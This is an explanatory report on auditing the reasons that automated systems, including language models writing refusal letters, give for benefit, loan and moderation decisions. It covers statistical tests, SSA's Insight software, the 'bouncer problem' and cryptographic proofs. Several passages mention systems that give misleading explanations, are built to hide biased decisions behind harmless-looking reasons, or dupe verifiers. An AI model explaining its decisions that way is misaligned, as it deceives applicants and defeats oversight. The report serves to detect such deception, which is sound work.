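Comparing letters is hard because the wording can differ when the grounds are the same and match when the grounds differ. A common shortcut is to score how similar two texts are. One such score, cosine similarity on word counts, is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

| Two sentences | Similarity | Same ground? |
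|---|---|---|
| "We refused your application because of your income" and "We refused your application because of your savings" | 0.90 | No |
| "Your savings exceed $3,000" and "You have too much money in the bank" | 0 | Yes |

Newer measures that compare meanings would do better on the second pair. They would probably still give the first pair a high similarity score, since the sentences differ in only one word. In a full letter, with its standard paragraphs on deadlines and appeals, that one word would hardly affect the score.

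Human coders can read each letter and use a checklist to record the grounds it gives. Two people should code each letter independently, so that the auditor can measure how often they agree. With about 1,900 letters and two minutes per reading, this takes around 125 hours, which a large agency can do once a year but not every week. Benefit limits are easy to code, but moderation rules are harder because a coder may have to decide whether "hostile language" in a notice refers to the rule on harassment or the one on hate speech.

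If the system records a reason code with each decision, a computer can compare the codes exactly and at almost no cost. But the applicant reads a letter, and the language model that writes it may cite income when the code is for savings. So the auditor must compare each letter with its code as well as the codes with each other. Overlapping codes cause false alarms, as they would in the EU's database of moderation decisions, where a platform can correctly file the same rifle listing under either of two headings.

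Using another language model as the judge is cheaper than using people, and the model can handle free text. But it can also make mistakes, as Ranucci and colleagues' model did when sorting platform policies.

Suppose the judge reads 95% of letters correctly and its errors are random. Even if the system is perfectly uniform, the judge will read both letters of a pair correctly only about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so some matching pairs will look different. These errors lower the measured agreement in both of the auditor's comparisons and can hide part of a real gap between users.

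The other effect is worse, because it creates a gap where none exists. Suppose user A writes in English and user B in Spanish, and the judge reads 98% of English letters correctly but only 90% of Spanish ones. Two letters to user A will seem to match about 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), but a letter to user A and one to user B will seem to match only about 88% of the time (0.98 × 0.90). The auditor would report that Spanish speakers get different reasons, when the difference comes only from the judge's errors. To catch this, people should code a random sample of letters for each user version and check the judge's error rate on each.

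### Repeat agreement and cross-user agreement

Comparing user A's two letters measures repeat agreement, and comparing user A's first letter with user B's measures cross-user agreement. Suppose an audit of 640 cases produces these results.

| | A's first letter matches B's | A's first letter differs from B's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's two letters match | 464 | 80 | 544 |
| A's two letters differ | 48 | 48 | 96 |
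| Total | 512 | 128 | 640 |

Repeat agreement is 544 ÷ 640, or 85%, and cross-user agreement is 512 ÷ 640, or 80%. Without the repeat runs, the auditor would know only that one case in five got different grounds when the user changed, and might attribute all of that difference to the user's details. Most of it is random variation, and the user's details account for the 5-percentage-point gap between the two rates.

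To test whether this gap could be due to chance, the auditor looks at the discordant cases, in which one comparison matches and the other doesn't. There are 80 + 48 = 128 of them, or 20% of the total. The other cases raise or lower both figures equally, so they don't affect the gap. If the user made no difference, user B's letter would come from the same process as the others, and the discordant cases would split about evenly, 64 to 64. McNemar's test, the standard test for such a split, gives (80 − 48)² ÷ 128 = 8.0, for a p-value of about 0.005. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 8.4 points.

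The number of cases an audit needs depends on the share of discordant cases, p, and the smallest gap worth finding, d:

cases ≈ (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, so an audit of a system with no gap would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real gap of size d four times in five. With p = 0.20 and d = 0.05, the formula gives about 625 cases, or 1,875 letters.

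| Smallest gap to detect | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 cases | 3,920 cases | 7,850 cases |
| 5 points | 310 | 625 | 1,250 |
| 10 points | 75 | 155 | 310 |

An auditor won't know the discordant share in advance but can estimate it from a pilot of about 100 cases. A system that varies a lot from run to run needs a larger audit, because that variation makes the effect of the user harder to detect. Making the system more repeatable therefore reduces the number of cases needed to check for bias.

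Testing more details also takes more cases. An auditor who tests ten details, such as sex, religion and dialect, each at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of cases needed per detail from 625 to about 1,060. Ten reworded copies of the same case provide much less evidence than ten separate cases, because a quirk in the original would affect all of them.

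An audit that finds no significant gap has not shown that the gap is zero. If the 128 discordant cases had split evenly, the confidence interval would still have run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. An agency that wants to claim uniform treatment should decide before the audit the largest gap it would tolerate, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

The three-run design can miss differences in how the system treats users. Suppose that for applicants over both limits, the system cites income to user A 60% of the time and savings 40% of the time, but always cites income to user B. User A's two letters will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while user A's and user B's will match 60% of the time. Cross-user agreement is therefore higher than repeat agreement, even though the system treats the two users differently.

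Running user B twice as well solves this. User B's letters always match each other, so the average repeat agreement is (52 + 100) ÷ 2 = 76%, which is 16 points above the cross-user figure. Apart from chance variation, cross-user agreement cannot exceed this average, and the two are equal only when the system gives both users each set of grounds equally often. The fourth run increases the number of letters by a third, which is usually worth it.

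Even a clear gap doesn't show who got the worse letter, so the auditor has to go back to the grounds and count, for example, how often each user's letters named both limits. Both users' letters may also agree perfectly and still be wrong, so the test file should include the expected grounds from the start.

### Workday's two tests

Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, published two studies in 2026 on how stable AI explanations are. In the first, *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to explain why a shop had recommended a product to a fictional customer. They then altered the customer's history, for instance by adding random items or shuffling the order, and asked for the explanation again. With 20 customers, five kinds of change and five levels of severity, this produced 500 pairs of explanations per model.

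The researchers scored each pair on shared words, shared keywords, phrasing and length, and combined these into one figure between 0 and 1, which averaged about 0.51. Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?*, a summary for customers, concludes that the models substantially rewrote their explanations even after trivial changes, and reacted to "the mere presence of a change, not its size".

The evidence doesn't support that second conclusion, because Zhang and colleagues report no pair in which the history stayed the same. The average score was 0.533 after the mildest changes and 0.524 after the most severe, a drop of 1.7%. If the changes had caused the rewriting, larger changes should have caused noticeably more. A simpler explanation is that the models would have written a different text anyway. The difference is also too small to rely on, since the paper's averages by model give an overall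 score of 0.509 and its averages by severity give about 0.526 for what should be the same pairs.

Workday says a result of 0.6 on one part of the score shows that the models mostly kept the overall meaning, but that part is cosine similarity on word counts, which has the problem described above. Some of the changes should also have altered the explanation. The most severe version of one change replaced up to half of a customer's history with products from other categories, so an unchanged explanation would have been wrong. Workday acknowledges that consistency isn't always the right goal, that the study used synthetic shopping data, and that it did not test the workplace examples in its summary.

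The second study, *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, is more useful to an auditor. It used settings without random sampling, so that changes in the explanation would come mainly from changes in the input. The researchers removed one word at a time from a text and measured how much the model's confidence in its label fell, instead of asking the model to explain itself. They took the word whose removal lowered confidence the most as the explanation. They then edited the text, with changes such as typos, deletions and synonyms, and checked whether the top word had changed.

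Across 64,800 such comparisons on film reviews and news articles, the top word changed 47% of the time for two small, older models, BERT and RoBERTa, and 12.5% of the time for four larger language models. The older models almost never changed the label, so an audit that compared only decisions would have rated them almost perfectly consistent. But when the label stayed the same, their top word still changed about 47% of the time, compared with 7.5% to 13.3% for the larger models.

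The size of the models may explain the difference, since the larger ones had at least 56 times as many parameters. The type of edit also mattered. Replacing words with synonyms changed the top word in 2% to 3% of cases for both groups, while deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for the older models and 20% for the larger ones. An applicant who rephrases a sentence would therefore be much less likely to change the top word than one who leaves words out.

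Zhang and colleagues add that when Workday used the older models for personnel and compliance screening, auditors objected because correcting a typo could change the reason given for a risk flag. They give no figures for this. They also write that the EU's AI Act requires consistent explanations from high-risk systems, but the right to an explanation in Article 86 doesn't mention consistency. More importantly for an audit, they warn that a model can give the same misleading explanation every time.

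### Do people with the same reason get the same decision?

Matched sessions test whether like cases get like reasons. An auditor can also start from the reasons and look at the decisions that go with them. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for this:

- Consistency is the share of people given a certain reason who got the same decision.
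- Sufficiency is the share of people the reason is true of who got the decision it is said to justify, whatever reason they were given themselves.

Their example is a program that sorts landscape photos. If it labels one photo "savannah" because there is a zebra in it, sufficiency requires the same label for every photo with a zebra, including one where the program gave a baobab tree as its reason.

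Consistency is of little use for auditing refusal letters. If a lender cites "two missed payments" in 120 letters, all 120 applicants got the same decision, because only refused applicants get such letters. Consistency is therefore 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the lender had picked the reasons at random.

Sufficiency is harder to satisfy because it also counts the people who got no letter. If 500 applicants had two missed payments and the lender refused 310 of them, the sufficiency of that reason is 310 ÷ 500, or 0.62. The other 190 got their loans. An applicant told they were refused because of two missed payments might reasonably want to know how those 190 differed.

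The reason can still be true at a value of 0.62, because missed payments can count heavily against an applicant in a scoring model without being enough for a refusal by themselves. Auditors also need to compare the figure with the overall refusal rate. If the lender refuses 60% of all applicants, having missed two payments hardly changes an applicant's chances, but if the lender refuses 20%, the missed payments triple the risk of refusal.

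The test is much stricter for a fixed limit. Savings above $3,000 should always lead to a refusal, so sufficiency should be exactly 1.0. If an agency has paid 5 of the 400 people with savings above the limit, it has either made mistakes or applied an exception that it doesn't mention in its letters.

A reason can also have high sufficiency without being useful to the person who receives it. In one of Dasgupta and colleagues' tests on census data, a program explained why a model predicted that a 38-year-old farm worker earned no more than $50,000. A broad rule applied to 7,438 people in the data and had a sufficiency of 0.95. A narrower rule applied to 1,690 people and had a sufficiency of 0.98, but one of its conditions was a limit on the survey weight, a number statisticians use to scale up a sample, which is of no use to the worker.

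Neither measure would detect what happened to Ruth and Omar. The agency refuses everyone over the income limit and everyone over the savings limit, so both reasons score 1.0 on both measures even if it picks between them by coin toss. If a system's explanations depend on random choices, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest looking at one random seed, the number that fixes the outcome of those choices. Ruth's file then always yields the same letter, which hides the variation between sessions. An auditor therefore needs matched sessions as well as these two measures.

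### Reasons that never recur

Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that some explanations are impossible to check from examples, however many an auditor collects. Two systems could make the same decisions on an endless supply of cases, approving half and refusing half, but explain them differently. One gives every case its own explanation. The other sorts the cases into pairs, each with one approval and one refusal, and gives both members of a pair the same explanation. The first system has a consistency of 1.0, because no cases with different decisions share an explanation, while the second has a consistency of 0.5.

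An auditor who samples a finite number of cases will almost certainly not draw both members of any pair. Every explanation in the sample will then be unique under either system, so samples from the two systems will look alike. The auditor has to see a reason at least twice to learn whether it goes with a decision.

Letters from a language model have this problem, since hardly any two have identical text. Grouping them solves it, which is another reason to map letters to a list of grounds. Dasgupta and colleagues tested grouping with SHAP, which is perfectly consistent by construction. On the census data, 98% of the exact SHAP explanations were unique, so the auditor's method could not detect their consistency and estimated it at 0.02. After the researchers rounded the weights down to one decimal place, only 8% were unique and the estimate rose to 0.95.

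An audit needs more records when the list of possible grounds is longer. The researchers used decision trees as both the model and the explanation, so the true value was again 1.0. A tree with 64 possible explanations gave an accurate estimate from very few records, but one with 2,048 needed 4,300 records for the estimate to reach even 0.9.

Grouping grounds too broadly is just as bad. If the auditor files income and savings together under "financial criteria", Ruth's and Omar's letters will count as matching even though one cites income and the other savings. The list should be just long enough to separate grounds that call for different action from the applicant.

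Once the grounds are on a list, an agency can search its database for everyone a reason is true of. *DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to predict how much a patient would benefit from a treatment. The system writes a rule that describes the patient, runs the rule as a database query, and bases its prediction on the people the query finds, so two patients with the same rule must get the same prediction. A benefits agency could also run the query "savings above $3,000", but no query will find everyone who "failed to show sufficient need".

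### Auditing live records

Besides testing what the system can do, an agency can check its own records to see what it has told people. For a simple check, it can pull the files of everyone it refused last quarter who was over both limits and count the letters that listed both. If there were 2,000 such people and 1,400 complete letters, the other 600 people are in the same position as Ruth and Omar, and the agency can contact them at the addresses on file.

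Except where fixed limits apply, auditors will have difficulty finding two people in the records who are alike in every way that matters. Differences between groups may also come from facts in the files, as with the Saudi employees whose work experience GPT-4o mini misread. Live records can show that women's letters contain more false statements, but finding out why usually requires a matched test.

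To rerun a past case, the auditor needs the file as it stood at the time, the full prompt, the model's name and version, the settings, the draft letter and any changes staff made to it. Many systems keep only the final letter. Even a complete log won't allow an exact rerun if the provider has since changed the model.

An agency can watch for such changes by running the same 200 test cases every week. If the reasons given for these cases change, the system has changed. If only the reasons in live letters change, the cause is more likely to be new rules or different applicants. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that sufficiency depends on who applies, so a reason that was nearly always enough for refusal last year may not be this year, even with the same model.

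An audit can mistake a change of format for a change of substance. Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Redesigns Fully Favorable Disability Hearing Decisions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Social Security Administration (SSA), the US agency that pays disability benefits, announced a redesign of the documents it sends after certain fully favourable hearing decisions. A monitor based on text similarity would raise an alarm on the day the new documents appeared, though a redesign need not change the reasons for a decision. An auditor would need to know that date and the types of decision covered, but the announcement gave neither.

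How carefully people check a system's drafts also changes over time. The Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits warns that staff may check a new tool's work carefully at first and defer to it later, especially when they are overworked. If reviewers correct 8% of drafts in January and 2% in June, the drafts may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful. Adding a few draft letters with known errors to the queue would show whether reviewers still catch mistakes.

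Privacy limits what an auditor can do with live records. Disability files contain medical histories, and logging every prompt creates another copy of them. Auditors can often work with just the list of grounds and the few facts each one depends on, without names or full letters. But auditors can't compare groups once personal details are removed, and sometimes the agency never had those details. SSA has not collected data on race and ethnicity for decades, which the task force calls a serious obstacle to assessing bias. Matched sessions avoid both problems because the applicants are fictional and the auditor chooses their names.

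### Social Security's Insight software

The US Social Security Administration's Insight program is one of the best-documented tools for checking the reasons in official decisions. Judges at the agency decide disability appeals in long written rulings, and studies since the 1970s have found wide disparities between judges. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff in the agency's appeals office built Insight to find errors in these rulings. Appeals staff have had it since 2017 and hearing offices since 2018.

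Insight reads a draft or finished ruling, extracts the findings and reasoning, and looks up the claimant's details in the agency's case system. It then runs about 30 checks. For example, if a ruling relies on a regulation for people of a certain age, Insight compares the regulation with the claimant's date of birth. Staff see an alert and decide whether there is an error. The software can extract the findings reliably because the rules require judges to answer up to five questions in a fixed order, and the agency's templates lay out the answers the same way each time.

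The appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use Insight. Supervisors sent back 12.6% of the cases in which analysts had used it and 21.5% of the others. Analysts who used Insight also recorded more errors per case (0.9 compared with 0.7) and finished cases 4.7 days sooner. Using Insight was voluntary, so these differences may be partly due to more careful analysts choosing to use it. A second study found that two of the alerts were right more than 86% of the time.

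*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) found gaps in how the agency evaluated Insight. The hearing offices had recorded how often staff used the software and which alerts it raised, but not whether rulings improved, so the auditors could not tell whether it had reduced the number of cases sent back to judges. The appeals office had stopped tracking results after the first five months, and the agency's policy department had not checked that the alerts matched its policies. In the auditors' survey, 219 of 274 users considered the alerts accurate, though only 48% of the staff they contacted replied. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations as limited.

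Insight checks each ruling for internal contradictions and departures from policy. It would flag a ruling that gives a claimant's age as 49 in one place and applies the rule for people over 50 in another. It doesn't compare claimants, so if two people with the same medical evidence were denied for different reasons, and each ruling was coherent, neither ruling would trigger an alert.

The appeals office has come closer to such a comparison with another tool. It coded the reasons federal courts gave for sending cases back and displayed them in a coloured grid, with one column per court. Judges could see that a reason common in one district was rare in another, and most had never seen detailed data on their own decisions. The grid compares totals from courts that hear different cases, so it can't show whether two courts would treat the same case alike.

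SSA already has most of what it needs to compare reasons directly. The federal data catalogue's entry for *INSIGHT*, updated in March 2025, describes the program as producing structured data that was previously unavailable, although the data isn't public. SSA could search this data for claimants with the same findings on the first four questions and compare the reasons they were given on the fifth. In 2017, Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that SSA publish measures of how accurate and consistent its judges' disability decisions are. SSA agreed, but GAO lists the recommendation as open.

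## Can people outside the organisation tell whether the reasons are true?

All of these audits depend on the organisation's records or on its permission to run test cases. Applicants, journalists and charities usually have neither. The organisation may also have a motive to mislead them, since a lender that refuses people for being too old is unlikely to say so in its letters. An outsider can't tell from one letter whether the reason given is the real one. Outsiders who collect many letters can check reasons that apply to many people, but not a reason that applies to only one.

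### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare the applicant to someone turned away by a nightclub bouncer. The bouncer's real reason is the person's skin colour, but he blames their white shoes. The person can see that their shoes are white, but not whether he refuses everyone in white shoes. Similarly, Ruth can check that she earns $2,150 a month and that the agency refused her, but not whether it refuses everyone with that income.

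Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no single explanation can expose an organisation that hides its use of forbidden facts. Of all the possible yes/no rules that use only permitted facts, exactly half would refuse any given applicant. The organisation can therefore always find a permitted rule that fits the refusal, whatever rule it really used. A longer explanation doesn't help, because it still describes only one case.

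This applies only to reasons that are true of the person. If the agency wrongly writes that Ruth earns $3,000 a month, she can disprove it with a payslip.

### Incoherent pairs

If a bouncer says he is turning a guest away for wearing white shoes, and the guest then sees him admit someone else in white shoes, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. A system that relies only on permitted features never produces such a pair, but one whose decisions also depend on a protected feature, such as sex or age, always has at least one. Finding a pair proves that something other than the permitted features affected the decision. However, an outsider might have to test every possible applicant to find one, so a failed search is much weaker evidence that nothing else did.

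To see how long a search might take, Le Merrer and Trédan used German Credit, a public dataset that classifies 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks based on 24 features. They trained 30 small neural networks on it and treated four features as protected. They took 50 customers who were not in the training data, replaced each one's protected features with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the outcome changed. Swapping all four features changed the outcome for 4.25% of profiles, and swapping sex/status alone changed it for 0.27%.

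If a share p of pairs is incoherent, an outsider who tests n random pairs will miss all of the incoherent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce that probability to 1%, the outsider needs:

pairs = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Protected feature swapped | Profiles whose outcome changed | Pairs for 99% confidence, as published | Pairs for 99%, from the formula | Pairs for 99.9%, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
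| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 | 160 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 | 301 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 | 368 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 | 490 |
| Sex/status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 | 2,555 |

The published numbers are higher than the formula gives for 99% confidence, and the preprint, *The Bouncer Problem* (2019), has the same numbers. They fit a confidence level of 99.9%, except that the numbers for employment and age seem to be swapped.

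Even the smaller numbers of attempts are too many for one applicant. They are also based on averages over networks that differed a lot. For sex/status, the standard deviation was 0.51 percentage points, nearly twice the average, so some networks probably changed almost no outcomes. Finding an incoherent pair in one of those would take far more than 1,704 attempts.

Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a lender never approves a woman if it would refuse a man with the same file. Le Merrer and Trédan's analysis then gives:

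share of incoherent pairs = men's approval rate × (1 − α)

Here α is the women's approval rate divided by the men's. If the lender approves 60% of the men and 48% of the women, α is 0.8, the threshold in a US rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. Then 12% of pairs are incoherent, and 37 pairs are enough for 99% confidence. If the lender instead approves 59% of the women, only 1% of pairs are incoherent, and the outsider needs 459 pairs for the same confidence.

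Truthful explanations can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) tested whether decision trees trained on credit card data used the customer's sex. An auditor who tried random pairs needed an average of 176 to 905 queries to find out, depending on the depth of the tree. An auditor who could also see the path each decision took through the tree needed 17 to 54.

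This advantage disappears if the organisation may be lying, because the auditor then has to verify the explanations too. An auditor needs on the order of 100 pairs to find an effect that occurs in 1% of pairs, but on the order of 10,000 cases to check an explanation's accuracy to within one percentage point. When the risk of lying is high, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri therefore recommend ignoring this kind of explanation and comparing decisions instead.

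Comparing decisions can also mislead. If the system's output is random, the two decisions in a pair may differ by chance. Suppose a language model reaches different decisions in 5% of repeated runs on the same file. An outsider who tests 107 pairs will find about five with different decisions, even if the model ignores every protected feature. The outsider could again use repeat runs to measure how often decisions differ by chance, but the organisation may block anyone who sends that many requests.

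Outsiders also have to know which features the system uses. Two borrowers who seem identical may differ in bank data that neither has thought to mention. And the method can't detect what happened to Ruth and Omar, because the agency gave them different reasons for the same decision.

### How many letters does a group need?

People can pool the letters they have received instead of inventing applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, work out how much a group can learn this way. Their auditor sees the details, decision and explanation for each person in a random sample, but can't look inside the model.

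An explanation can be treated as a simple rule together with the range of cases it is meant to cover. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it refuses people who earn between $2,000 and $2,500 a month and have more than two late payments. The explanation is accurate if the lender refuses nearly everyone who fits that description. To check this, the auditor needs other people in the sample who fit it.

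The key quantity is locality (λ), the smallest share of the population that any one explanation covers. If an explanation covers one person in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 people will contain about ten people to test it on. If it covers one in a million, the pool will probably contain only the person who received it.

Suppose the auditor regards an explanation as bad if it is wrong for more than a share γ of the people it covers, and wants to know how many people received bad explanations. The auditor accepts a relative error of ε₁ in the threshold γ and an error of ε₂ in the final estimate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, this many people are enough:

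1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

They also prove a lower bound. For any auditing method, there is some combination of model and explanations for which the method gives a wrong estimate at least one time in three if the sample is no larger than:

c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two permitted errors, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the exponent on λ is close to 1, so both bounds grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. If each explanation covers a thousandth as many people, the auditor then needs about a thousand times as many letters.

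Explanations may have to cover very few people to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this with an artificial population spread over three nested spheres, where the system approves everyone on the inner and outer spheres and refuses everyone on the middle one. Each explanation draws a ball around one person and separates approvals from refusals inside it with a flat cut. In a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a flat cut to fit, while a small ball contains almost nobody. For a person on the outer sphere, every such explanation is either wrong for at least one in six of the people it covers or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features.

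An accurate explanation covers at most one person in 81 with 5 features, one in 19,683 with 10, and about one in 1.16 billion with 20. Twenty features is not unusual, since even the small German Credit dataset has 24.

Real applicants don't lie on nested spheres, so these figures are not estimates for an actual lender. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that outsiders can audit some rule-like explanations when there are few features. Their lower bound doesn't apply to data consisting only of yes/no answers, which can be easier to audit. Their analysis doesn't apply to SHAP, because SHAP doesn't specify which other people an explanation covers. But the link between coverage and sample size doesn't depend on the spheres, and *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) further supports it for explanations that predict the same outcome for everyone they cover.

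Outsiders can check a reason given in refusal letters if thousands of people share it, but not if it is unique to each person. Suppose a million people apply for a benefit and 50,000 of them have savings above $3,000. A random sample of 2,000 applicants will include about 100 of those people, enough to see whether the agency refuses nearly all of them.

Suppose a language model tells Ruth that the agency refused her because of "the pattern of deposits since March, in view of your two jobs and recent move". Probably nobody else fits that description, so even if the reason is true, she couldn't check it against other applicants' letters, however many she collected. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar problem with reasons that never recur.

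An explanation that passes the check may still be incomplete. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that an explanation can closely match the system's decisions and still mislead people in some other way.

### What can the recipient conclude?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it reveals more about a system than the decision alone does, by ruling out some of the ways the system might decide other cases. Several common kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactual explanations, fail this test if the recipient knows nothing about how complex the model is. This holds for any finite number of explanations.

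A lender may truthfully tell an applicant that they would have passed with a credit utilisation of 35%. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, the applicant cannot conclude that they would also have passed at 34%. Such explanations are informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, such as a decision tree with few levels or a score that changes only gradually.

If Ruth knows that the benefit has fixed limits, she can learn a lot from one sentence about the $2,000 income limit, because it applies to everyone who earns more. She would learn much less from the same sentence if it came from a model whose workings she didn't know. An organisation can therefore make its explanations more useful by also publishing a general description of how its system works.

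### Giving an auditor access to the model

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model, though they leave open what kind. Being able to query the model freely would already solve much of the problem, because the auditor could invent people who fit an explanation instead of waiting for real ones. A standard formula used in *XAudit* gives the number of tests needed. With n tests, the probability that the measured accuracy is off by Δ or more is at most:

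2 × e^(−2Δ²n)

738 fictional applicants are enough to measure an explanation's accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the explanation covers only one real person in a billion. But the applicants have to be realistic, because the model may behave differently on combinations of facts that never occur.

Trade secrets don't rule out such an audit, since EU courts and data protection authorities can already inspect material that a company wants to keep confidential. Making sure that the auditor is testing the model that makes the real decisions is harder. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri point out that if the organisation answers every query with an entirely different model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. They suggest that the organisation give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

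An auditor can also have the organisation do most of the checking without having to trust its results. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies ways to verify a rate that a model's owner claims. In a simple version, an agency claims that 90% of its refusal letters list every ground. The auditor picks 1,000 cases at random, and the agency reports whether each letter does. The auditor confirms that the reported rate is about 90%, then rechecks a random few cases. To inflate the rate by 5 points, the agency would have to misreport at least 50 of the 1,000 cases. An auditor who rechecks 59 has a 95% chance of catching at least one.

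In general, detecting a gap of g takes on the order of 1/g rechecks, while an auditor working alone would have to evaluate on the order of 1/g² cases. The method assumes that the auditor uses fresh cases and that the model doesn't change during the audit. Couteau and colleagues also allow for honest disagreement between the two sides, but their guarantee then holds only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the agency and the auditor read 3% of letters differently, the auditor can only verify claims about the rate to within a margin of more than 6 percentage points. This limit matters for content moderation, where people often disagree about which rule a notice refers to.

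### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can link an explanation to the model that made the decision while keeping the model secret. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage system that does this. In the first stage, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's internal numbers without revealing them. If the lender later substitutes another model, it won't match the commitment.

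For each applicant, the lender then sends the decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof lets the applicant's computer confirm that the lender calculated the explanation as declared, using the committed model, without learning anything else about the model's internal numbers. ExpProof uses a version of LIME, which fits a simpler model to the system's decisions about artificial applicants similar to the real one. The lender and the applicant each supply a random number, and the sum determines the set of artificial applicants, so that the lender can't choose a convenient set.

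With standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it about 0.12 seconds. This would be practical for a mortgage decision, but the models were tiny. They were neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and forests of five or six decision trees. The delay would probably be much longer for a large language model.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) develops proofs that a committed model produced a particular output, and these proofs require less computation than earlier ones. If a language model wrote Ruth's letter, such a proof could show which model wrote it, but not whether the reason in the letter led to the decision.

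ExpProof solves an important part of the bouncer problem. It prevents a lender from deciding with one model and explaining another, and an applicant can check this with only their own letter. But the proof shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly. Balagopalan and colleagues found that LIME can be inaccurate, and more so for some groups than for others. ExpProof's developers acknowledge that it also can't detect a model designed to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions.

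*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a proof about a model's overall performance may not hold for new cases if it is based on test data the provider already knew, and that auditors need fresh, independent data. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues more generally that dishonest providers can exploit loopholes in technical verification to gain trust they don't deserve. An applicant who sees "cryptographically verified" on a refusal letter could easily think it means the reason is true.

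### Letters donated by users

Users can also organise their own investigation. Le Merrer and Trédan cite researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing with 43 accounts that acted as customers. A group that knows what it is looking for can coordinate tests like this without having to trust the company's explanations.

Relying on volunteers is much less efficient. If there are N combinations of features, all equally common, it takes about N × ln(N) random volunteers to see every combination at least once. That is about 7,100 people for 10 yes/no features and about 14.5 million for 20.

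Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations". This goes further than their own upper bound, which shows that a large enough random sample is enough for an audit when each explanation covers many people. But donated letters are rarely a random sample, because people whom an agency has refused are the most likely to send theirs in. With only refusals in the pool, every reason would seem to lead to a refusal, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the agency had paid others with the same savings. They would also need to recruit people who got the benefit, who have little reason to take part.

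Privacy is another obstacle. To find an incoherent pair, the organisers have to know every fact about both people that could legitimately have affected the decisions. For a loan, this includes their savings and possibly their employment. Removing names gives limited protection, because a detailed financial history may be enough to identify someone.

Small groups can still find some defects. When Ruth reads Omar's letter, she learns that the benefit has a savings limit and that her own savings are above it. She can then ask the agency why it didn't tell her.

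## How can a system be built to give the same reasons?

Outsiders can check a reason only if many people receive it, so uniform reasons are easier to check. There are five main ways to build a system that gives uniform reasons, and an organisation can combine them.

| Design | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rules engine decides and records reason codes, and a language model only words them | Like cases get the same decision and the same codes | The code may misstate the law, or the model may add or drop a ground |
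| Fixed templates | The same codes always produce the same text | Cases that no template fits |
| A language model decides, but must pick its grounds from a closed list and quote its evidence | Comparable grounds, and quotations that really are in the file | Another session may pick a different ground |
| The system writes the reasons once and stores them | One person gets the same reasons every time they ask | Two people may have different stored reasons |
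| Training makes a model's explanations and behaviour agree | Nothing in a single case, only better agreement on average | Vague explanations, and situations missing from the training |

### From the facts to the letter

In June 2020, San Diego County notified a man who lived alone that it would end his CalFresh benefits, California's version of SNAP. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, reprint part of the decision on his appeal. With its figures, a rules engine would work like this:

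1. The county enters the facts. The man earned $336 every two weeks and received $900 in unemployment benefits. Multiplying by 2.167 gives monthly amounts of $728.11 and $1,950.30, or $2,678.41 in total.
2. The engine applies the rule. The ordinary income limit for one person was $1,354 a month, but some households had a higher limit of $2,082. His income exceeded both.
3. The engine records a reason code, such as GROSS_INCOME, with the two amounts, the limit and the regulation (section 63-409.111).
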